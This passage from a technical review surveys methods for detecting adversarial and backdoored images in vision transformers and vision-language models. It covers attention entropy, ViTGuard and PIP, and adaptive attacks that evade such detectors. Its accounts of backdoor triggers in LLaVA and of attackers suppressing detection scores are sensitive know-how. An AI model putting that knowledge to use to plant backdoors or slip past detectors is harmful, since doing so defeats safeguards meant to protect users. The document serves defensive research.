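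The weights in row $i$ are positive, add up to one, and give the proportions in which the network mixes the values of all the tokens. Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ if $A_{ij}$ is large. The network then adds the output to the old token, so the token keeps its earlier content. Each block computes attention 12 times in parallel with different matrices, in units called heads.

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so its entropy, $H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$, needs no rescaling. With 197 tokens, it lies between 0 and 7.62 bits. One image has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 rows, so its "attention entropy" depends on which rows are used. *DetectViT* uses only the CLS row of each head and leaves out the weight that CLS gives to itself. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) averages the entropy over every row and head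 in a layer.

A heatmap of attention weights averaged across heads can look diffuse even when every head is narrowly focused, so it matters whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. If one head attends only to the first patch and another only to the second, each has an entropy of zero, so their average entropy is zero. Averaging the weights first gives a map with half its weight on each of the two patches and an entropy of 1 bit.

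Attention rollout combines the layers into one map. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, $W_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the content that each token keeps:

$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1},$$

starting from $\tilde A_0 = A_0$ in the first layer. The CLS row of the product is the map. Suppose that a network has two layers, that CLS attends only to patch 1 in both, and that patch 1 attends only to patch 2 in the first. The CLS row then gives 0.25 to CLS itself, 0.5 to patch 1 and 0.25 to patch 2. Patch 2 gets credit although CLS never attended to it directly, because its content had already moved into the token for patch 1.

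### High weights on patches that hardly matter

Unlike a saliency map, attention weights and plain rollout don't depend on the class, so the maps for "banana" and "toaster" are identical. They also leave out the values $v_j$, which determine what each token contributes. Suppose the CLS token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the class score for the first patch and 5 for the second. The first patch adds 0.09 to the score and the second adds 0.5. The heatmap would highlight the first patch, although about 85% of the score comes from the second.

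Real transformers show an extreme version of this mismatch. Some tokens receive a large share of the attention wherever the object is, and they tend to lie in plain background such as sky or wall. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these tokens in OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. The tokens hold information about the whole image and retain little about their own patch. In a related model, a simple classifier using only one of these tokens correctly labelled 84.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 73.3% using the token at the centre of the image and 85.6% using the CLS token.

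Jiang and colleagues could move the bright spots in the attention map anywhere by editing those neurons, even into the shape of a heart. When they moved the spots to an extra token outside the image, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Deleting the spots lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the tokens are useful, but their position in the picture hardly matters. Jiang and colleagues also defended the model against misleading text in photographs by moving the spots onto it, which hid the text's content and made the model 43% more robust to such text. In that case, a high attention weight marked a region whose content the model could no longer use.

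These tokens also make the entropy harder to interpret. Suppose one background token takes half of the CLS row's weight and the other 195 patches share the rest equally. The entropy is then 4.8 bits, equivalent to about 28 equally weighted patches. If a disturbance reduced that token's share to a tenth of the row, the equivalent number would rise to about 159, even though the other patches would still have equal weights. A clean image's map could therefore be compact because of a single background patch, and might become diffuse only because that patch lost weight.

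Some newer transformers have extra tokens, called registers, to absorb this surplus attention. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), registers move the surplus out of the background without removing it. Entropy computed over the patches alone would then exclude the surplus, so a threshold chosen for a model without registers would probably not suit a model with them.

### ViTGuard and reconstructed images

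ViTGuard uses attention to compare two versions of an image. It hides a random half of the patches, and a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to fill in hidden patches, reconstructs them. The classifier then processes both the incoming image $x$ and the reconstruction $x'$. The first detector computes the distance between the CLS rows of their rollout maps,

$$d = \big\|\tilde a(x) - \tilde a(x')\big\|_2,$$

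and flags the image if $d$ exceeds a threshold set on clean images. The second does the same with the content of the CLS token.

The distance $d$ measures how much the attention changes after reconstruction, not how diffuse it is. If a map has all its weight on one patch, spreading that weight evenly gives a distance of about 1.00, but moving it all to a different patch gives 1.41. If the incoming image and its reconstruction had equally diffuse maps, the distance could be close to zero.

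Sun and colleagues tested the attention detector with two patch sizes, three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet) and nine attacks, counting only attacks that succeeded. The detector worked well, with an AUC above 0.90 in 53 of the 54 combinations. The exception was an AUC of 0.85 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on Tiny-ImageNet.

They also ran a control that many saliency detectors lack. Using the same reconstructions, they compared the attention and CLS detectors with simpler scores. These are the AUCs on Tiny-ImageNet, as *ViTGuard* reports them, with the better of two settings in the last column:

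| Attack | Attention | CLS content | Pixel error of the reconstruction | Change in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.627 | 0.946 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.668 | 0.828 |
| SGM, from a ResNet | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.736 |
| TR, from another transformer | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.925 | 0.861 |

Patch-Fool alters a few whole patches to disrupt attention. The last two attacks build the image on a different network and rely on it to fool the target too. Attention adds a lot of information for Patch-Fool. It does no better than the class probabilities for Carlini-Wagner, and the CLS token's content is more useful for the other attacks.

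For Tiny-ImageNet, Sun and colleagues took the attention from the second of 12 layers, which had worked best in a preliminary test against FGSM. At that depth, the network has presumably done little to identify the object, and the attention may mainly reflect the altered texture. The attention detector's performance also depends on the design of the transformer. On CaiT, a variant that adds the CLS token only in its last layers, its AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, while the CLS detector's stayed at 0.90 or above.

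Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the classifier, the autoencoder and both detectors. They added the two distances to the Carlini-Wagner objective so that the attack would keep them small. This attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With both detectors set to a false positive rate of 1%, 24.3% and 11.6% respectively still evaded detection. At a rate of 5%, these figures fell to 6.7% and 5.6%.

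They conclude that the attack failed, but this seems to overstate the detector's success at the stricter setting. On CIFAR-100, about 44% of the images that fooled the classifier also escaped detection. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been, since the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack had reduced the classifiers' accuracy to below 0.3% on both datasets. Sun and colleagues point out that hiding patches at random makes the attack harder to optimise.

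### Protego and attention deviation

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, trained a single linear layer to classify images as clean or adversarial from the values in the CLS token after the attention layers. They tested it on ImageNet with three transformers and six attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM (an iterated attack with momentum), Carlini-Wagner and Patch-Fool. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for LID, an older detector based on the dimension of neighbouring activations. In their summary, they report that every score was above 0.95, but two of the 18 were lower, both for the transformer with 32-pixel patches.

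This detector measures the tokens that attention produces, not the attention itself. Its linear layer can use any difference between the two sets of tokens, even one unrelated to where the attention went. The attention maps in the paper are illustrations. On a photograph of an eagle, they cover the head and beak. After an attack, gradient rollout, which weights the attention by gradients so that the map depends on a class, emphasises the edges of the picture instead. The paper supports this displacement with only a few examples.

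Two details make the high AUCs hard to interpret. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 33% of images for the transformer with 16-pixel patches, yet the detector's AUC was 0.979. If the test had included the failed attacks and the detector could not tell them from clean images, the AUC could not have exceeded 0.67. So either the test excluded them or the detector detects the perturbation even when it does not change the transformer's prediction. Wu, Pan and colleagues also describe subtracting the clean image's features from the adversarial ones. If they did this in the test as well as in training, the detector would need the clean original, which a defender does not have.

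They claim that the method withstands attackers who know about it but report no test of this, and they acknowledge that it transfers poorly between models.

A third approach, "attention deviation", is not based on attention weights despite its name. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer and find that clean and adversarial images produce different maps. They attribute the difference to a shift in the image's features that makes the model's attention deviate, and their framework is designed to capture this deviation, which is a displacement in an ordinary saliency map. The abstract describes the results only as in line with expectations and gives no detection rate to compare with the other two approaches.

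### Attention entropy in attacked and altered images

None of these three detectors measures entropy. Most measurements of attention entropy come from studies of related problems, and their results do not all agree.

Backdoored models provide the most detailed figures. *DetectViT* computes the entropy $H^{(l,h)}$ of the CLS row for every head $h$ in layer $l$, but the warning sign is disagreement between heads:

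$$S = \max_l\, \mathrm{Var}_h\big(H^{(l,h)}\big).$$

A faint trigger spread over the whole image makes some attention heads attend broadly and others narrowly, which raises the variance of entropy across heads. For example, four heads with entropies of 3, 3, 7 and 7 bits have the same mean as four heads with 5 bits each, but a variance of 4 instead of 0. A test for high average entropy could therefore miss every triggered image. On LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, the variance score detected 96% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 3%.

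Triggers confined to a patch instead drew nearly all heads to the same small region, and a separate score for overlap between heads detected 90% to 100% of these triggers. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) also found sharply lower entropy for poisoned images, while clean images kept relatively high entropy. For that kind of attack, a diffuse map would be a sign of a clean image.

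The false alarms in *DetectViT* show how much clean images vary. Its thresholds should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images per score if the scores follow a bell curve. With 128 photographs of plants and animals for calibration, the two scores together flagged 0.17% of clean images in one experiment. With photographs of food instead, they flagged 8.5%.

An attacker who knew about the scores could suppress them while planting the backdoor, but this usually made the attack much less effective. For the faint trigger on LLaVA, detection fell from 96% to zero, but the attack's success rate also fell from 99% to 35%. Someone who only alters an image could not suppress the scores this way, and the experiments include no ordinary adversarial images.

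Harmless changes to an image also affect attention entropy. Gao and colleagues blurred ImageNet photographs or added Gaussian noise, and compared the average entropy in each layer with that of the originals. For both changes, the difference had one sign in the early layers and the opposite sign later. Their text is inconsistent about which sign means broader attention. Either way, the reversal is a problem for a detector, because a blurred photograph could look more diffuse than a sharp one in some layers and less diffuse in others.

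Broad attention may protect a model from attack. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that locates abnormalities in brain scans. The study sorted the scans into five groups by "attention degree", the average number of tokens to which each token attends in the last layer, and attacked them with PGD. The attack did less damage to scans with a higher attention degree, both in an ordinary model and in an adversarially trained one, whose attention was already broader. A plausible reason is that a token that averages over many others depends less on any one of them. If the same holds for image classifiers, a detector that flags diffuse attention would tend to flag the clean images that are hardest to attack.

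Visible patches usually make attention more concentrated, as they do with saliency maps. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, 2022) showed that a patch can direct every token's attention to a single token the attacker controls. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that a patch of random noise in the corner left a robot-control model's attention largely unchanged, while an adversarial patch in the same place attracted much of it. The defence *STRAP-ViT* (2026) looks for tokens that stand out statistically and scrambles them, which brought accuracy under patch attacks to within 2% to 3% of normal.

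Imperceptible attacks do not always leave the same attention pattern. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that imperceptibly alters an image to push an object detector's attention toward a chosen target pattern. Several quite different targets badly impaired detection. The damage seems to come from disrupting the normal pattern, and the attacker has some choice over what replaces it.

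### Vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and passes them, together with a question, to a language model that writes the answer. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) detect adversarial images from the attention that the first word of the answer gives to the image tokens. They ask an unrelated question about every image, "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. InstructBLIP, their main model, has 32 image tokens and 32 layers, so keeping the highest weight among the heads for each token in each layer gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, trained on 5,000 clean images and their PGD versions, then classifies this pattern as clean or adversarial.

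The results below are for that one classifier. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test images | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | PGD, budget 2/255 | 38.2% | 1% |
| COCO | PGD, budget 4/255 | 82.8% | 1% |
| COCO | PGD, budget 8/255 (as in training) | 96.5% | 1% |
| COCO | Carlini-Wagner | 97.8% | 1% |
| ImageNet | PGD, budget 8/255 | 93.8% | 10% |
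| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 10% |
| NIPS 2017 | Attack-Bard, made on other models | 100% | 5.5% |

The detector transfers well to other attacks but misses most of the weakest ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained it on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and it flags 10% of clean photographs from ImageNet, ten times the rate for COCO. They attribute the 10% rate to unfamiliar attacks, but an attack cannot change the score of a clean image. One COCO result also has a 10% rate, but it is identical to an ImageNet result and is probably a copying error. Asking three unrelated questions about each image, and flagging it only when all three raised an alarm, reduced the ImageNet rate to about 6%.

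These measurements do not show how widely attention spreads over the image. Each of InstructBLIP's 32 tokens can combine information from anywhere in the image, unlike a patch, so attention that is diffuse over the tokens need not be diffuse over the image. The signal also lies in particular tokens, since a decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of the attacks, though it flagged about 15% of clean images. *PIP* does not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

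In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, a later paper on repairing attacked images, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how far the attention moves. Carlini-Wagner attacks lowered InstructBLIP's score on 1,000 questions from 76 to 25. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and adversarial attention, which is zero for identical distributions, was 3.39. The divergence again measures any kind of change, and one token in particular gained weight.

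Their repair experiments suggest that this change in attention is only weakly related to the wrong answers. Adding random noise to adversarial images brought the attention much closer to that of the clean images, but the answers were still wrong. They also adjusted the images to bring the attention closer to the clean pattern. The smallest adjustment raised the score from 25 to 27 even though the divergence grew to 3.79, and only larger adjustments improved both.

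The clearest description of a diffuse map in this field is of a Grad-CAM saliency map in *Hidden Tail* (2025), which presents an attack that makes a model produce extremely long answers. In the example for Qwen2.5-VL, the map is sparse for the clean image but intense and "broadly diffused" over the whole picture for the adversarial image. The paper attributes the sparse map to the model relying more on the text of the question. The diffuse map could therefore partly mean that the model used the image more, not that it used the wrong parts. The attack in *VIP* (2025) is instead meant to hide a chosen region from the model, and the rollout maps shift away from that region.

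Unaltered photographs can also produce diffuse maps in these models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports diffuse, poorly localised maps for CLIP and BLIP-2 on cluttered scenes from ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Misleading text in a picture shifted the maps onto the text. Adversarially trained CLIP had smoother, less concentrated maps than the original, whereas adversarial training makes the gradient maps of ordinary classifiers sparser. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) uses the entropy of attention over the objects in a picture to detect hallucinations, where a model describes things that are not there, so unusual entropy could also accompany an ordinary mistake.

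## Attackers who know about the test

Nearly all the attacks described so far aimed only to fool the classifier. ViTGuard was tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and tries to get past it as well. Yap and colleagues, like Amirian and colleagues, tried their entropy tests only against standard attacks.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defense should be tested against attackers who know how it works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A fresh random sample of pixels for every image, which Yang and colleagues suggest as a way to speed up leave-one-out, would probably qualify. A fixed entropy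 threshold probably would not, because an attacker could estimate it by submitting images and seeing which ones raise an alarm.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that ordinary testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. The researchers consider tests against attackers who don't know about the defense to be of very limited use. This may be too strict for some settings. Attackers such as those in the phishing study rely mostly on simple edits, and a detector that stops only such attackers could still be worth having. But its detection rate may fall once attackers learn about it.

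### What a fair test requires

A fair test starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the image. Without one, it is hard to say whether a successful attack refutes the defence. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, ran into this problem with AmI, the face-recognition detector that Ma and Ye later re-tested. AmI's developers had published no limit on the attacker, and told Carlini only in correspondence that they meant changes of at most 0.01 to any pixel value. Carlini created adversarial images within that limit without taking AmI into account, and AmI detected none of them, although it flagged 9.9% of clean images.

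*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI with a different setting still works against this attack. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, so a changed defence needs a new test.

The same paper recommends trying many attacks and counting an image as a failure of the defence if any attack succeeds on it. For example, if two attacks each succeed on 40% of images, with no overlap, their average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80%.

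Carlini and colleagues add that attacks must suit the particular defence and that experimenters should find out why an attack failed. An unsuitable attack can fail even against a weak detector. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. They conclude that nobody can automate such tests, because no single approach worked against all thirteen.

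Evaluations against attackers who know about the detector are becoming more common. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses only attacks that target the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation, and *USAD* (2026) includes a test in which the attacker has full access to both.

### ML-LOO against an informed attacker

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO, which flags images with unusual differences among their importance scores, against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. They used the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and set each detector to a false positive rate of 5%.

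| Detector | Fooled the classifier | Evaded the detector | Did both | Average change ($L_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 100% | 0.31 |
| Single layer, standard deviation | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Multi-layer, standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| Multi-layer, interquartile range | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The single-layer detector, which thresholds the dispersion of one saliency map, offered almost no protection. The multi-layer versions did better, mainly because trying to evade them made it harder for the attacker to change the predicted class. The standard-deviation version flagged none of the attacked images and helped only because the attacker failed to change the predicted class of 48% of the images while also trying to evade the detector.

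For the interquartile version, the attack failed on 64% of the images, because 42% did not fool the classifier and the detector flagged another 22%. The detector therefore caught 22 out of every 58 images that fooled the classifier, or about 38%. At the same false positive rate, it had caught 98% of the images from a Carlini-Wagner attack that was not designed to evade it.

The detector does make the attack harder. Without a detector, the attack succeeded on every image. With the interquartile version, it failed on almost two thirds of them, and the successful changes were on average more than three times as large. Larger changes are easier for a person or another program to notice. The average also leaves out the failed images, some of which might have needed even larger changes.

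The changes were still fairly small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_2$ of 1.07 is about 5 of 255 levels per value, up from about 1.4 without a detector. Many of the experiments described earlier allowed changes of 8 levels.

A more serious objection is that the attack only approximated the interquartile detector, so the 36% is a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve. The approximation seems to have mattered, because the attack on the standard-deviation detector could use that detector's actual statistic and evaded it every time. If a better approximation had evaded the interquartile detector with every image that fooled the classifier, the joint success rate would have been 58%, slightly worse for the defender than the 52% for the standard-deviation detector.

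The 64% failure rate depends on how well this particular attack searched, so the images it failed on may not be safe from a stronger one. Yang and colleagues mention an acceptable size for the change but state no maximum, and a large enough change could turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog, which the detector would accept about 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues describe ML-LOO's performance against attackers with complete access as "competitive". They cite earlier work in which LID and KD+BU failed against informed attackers, but they did not run the same test on those detectors.

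### A detector trained against informed attackers

Developers can try to prepare a detector for such attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, a verifier, on images meant to fool both. Their detector flags an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

They compared it with four common detectors, which use the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" computed from all its class scores, or its internal activations. When the attack targeted each detector directly, 97% to 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, at false positive rates of about 5%. The AUCs ranged from 0.006 to 0.37, all worse than chance.

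The verifier did much better, mostly because it was trained on informed attacks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, leaving out this training reduced its AUC from 0.82 to 0.01. But many attacks still evaded the verifier. The middle columns below give the share of successful attacks that did so. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Evaded, $L_\infty$ limit 8/255 | Evaded, $L_2$ limit 3.0 | Largest $L_2$ possible at $L_\infty$ = 8/255 |
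|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 1.7 |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 1.7 |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 5.2 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat the $L_2$ results as a limitation in how well the verifier handles different types of change, but the size of the change could also explain much of the pattern. The last column is not from their paper and assumes the usual image sizes of 32 by 32 pixels for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 96 by 96 for STL-10. An $L_2$ limit of 3.0 allows a larger overall change than the verifier was trained on for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but a smaller one for STL-10, the only dataset where the verifier did better under this limit.

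None of these detectors uses a saliency map, so the results don't directly measure how well an entropy test would work. But they suggest that a fixed threshold on a single statistic would probably do poorly against an attacker who can compute that statistic.

### Misleading maps

A normal-looking saliency map does not prove that an image is clean. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), Zheng, Li and Liu produced misclassified images whose explanations look coherent, whereas an ordinary attack left a noisy, diffuse map.

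Anyone who controls a model's training can also make it give misleading maps for all images while its accuracy stays the same. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) showed this with maps that had ordinary entropy, so a test of spread would not reveal the manipulation. The manipulated models were 97.7% accurate at telling real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, compared with 97.2% for models trained to focus on regions that people had marked as important.

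They propose a change to Grad-CAM as a remedy. Grad-CAM explains a single class score $F_c$, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a region that raises all the scores together and has no effect on the answer. DiffGradCAM instead explains the difference

$$\Delta_c = F_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} F_j,$$

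where $C$ is the number of classes. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out.

Piland and colleagues made maps of 5,000 ImageNet photographs before and after manipulating each of four networks. These are the average squared differences between the two maps, on a scale where saliency runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
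| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less on three networks but slightly more on ConvNeXt. On unmanipulated networks, its maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, so little is lost by switching to it, but it is also unlikely to separate adversarial from clean images any better. Piland and colleagues report no test against a model trained specifically to mislead DiffGradCAM, which is what an adaptive attacker would use.

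### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that one can turn a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ into a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$, though the classifier may be extremely slow. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't need to recover the right class.

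Here a "detector" is the whole system, which either classifies an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ with label $y$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either answers $y$ or rejects. If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier gives the same answer. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that image.

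To see that this works, suppose that an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat x$, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$.

- If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its answer must be $y$, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
- If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

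$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$, and $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the detector must again output $y$. The classifier is therefore right in both cases for every image on which the detector is robust.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither codeword. The receiver can reliably recover the message by choosing the nearer codeword, but only if at most one digit flipped.

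The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a threshold on the entropy of a saliency map. Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. This detector rejects an image whenever the classifier assigns a different class to some other image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. It rejects or misclassifies every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust, so it can have many false alarms.

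The search makes the new classifier slow. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images. Nobody could check them all, so Tramèr instead uses the classifier to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Robust classification seems to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A detector robust at $\varepsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a classifier equally robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

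Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The share of images on which a detector fails is at most the sum of its false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The results of 12 detectors therefore implied classifiers far more robust than the best existing ones. The developers of one detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. The main reason is that most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The 12 include all three detectors that Yang and colleagues compared with ML-LOO. The attribution-based method of Jha and colleagues is one of the two exceptions, but only because they made the modest claim of at least 30% on ImageNet, compared with 55% for an existing classifier at half the distance.

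ML-LOO wasn't among the 14 detectors, but a similar calculation applies to it. After training on PGD images of mixed strength, it caught 98% of those with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%. If its ResNet misclassified about 9% of clean images, which is typical for a network of that size, the system would fail on at most 16% of images (9% + 5% + 2%). If that held for all attacks within the budget, it would imply a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at about 4/255, when the best known had about 79%. That alone would have been a reason to expect an attacker who knew about the test to do much better than PGD.

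The theorem does not rule out robust detection. People recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty, so robust classifiers presumably can exist. The theorem also allows that a detector could be robust at twice the distance a classifier can, which is a useful margin. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255. A fast detector might also exist where the only equally robust classifiers are too slow to use.

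The argument concerns the worst possible change within a given distance, so it doesn't limit how well a detector can do against particular attacks. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Visible patches are usually measured by the size of the region they cover, which doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't apply to detectors such as SpaNN. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that when attackers who knew about SpaNN made their patches harder for it to detect, the patches' effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect them.
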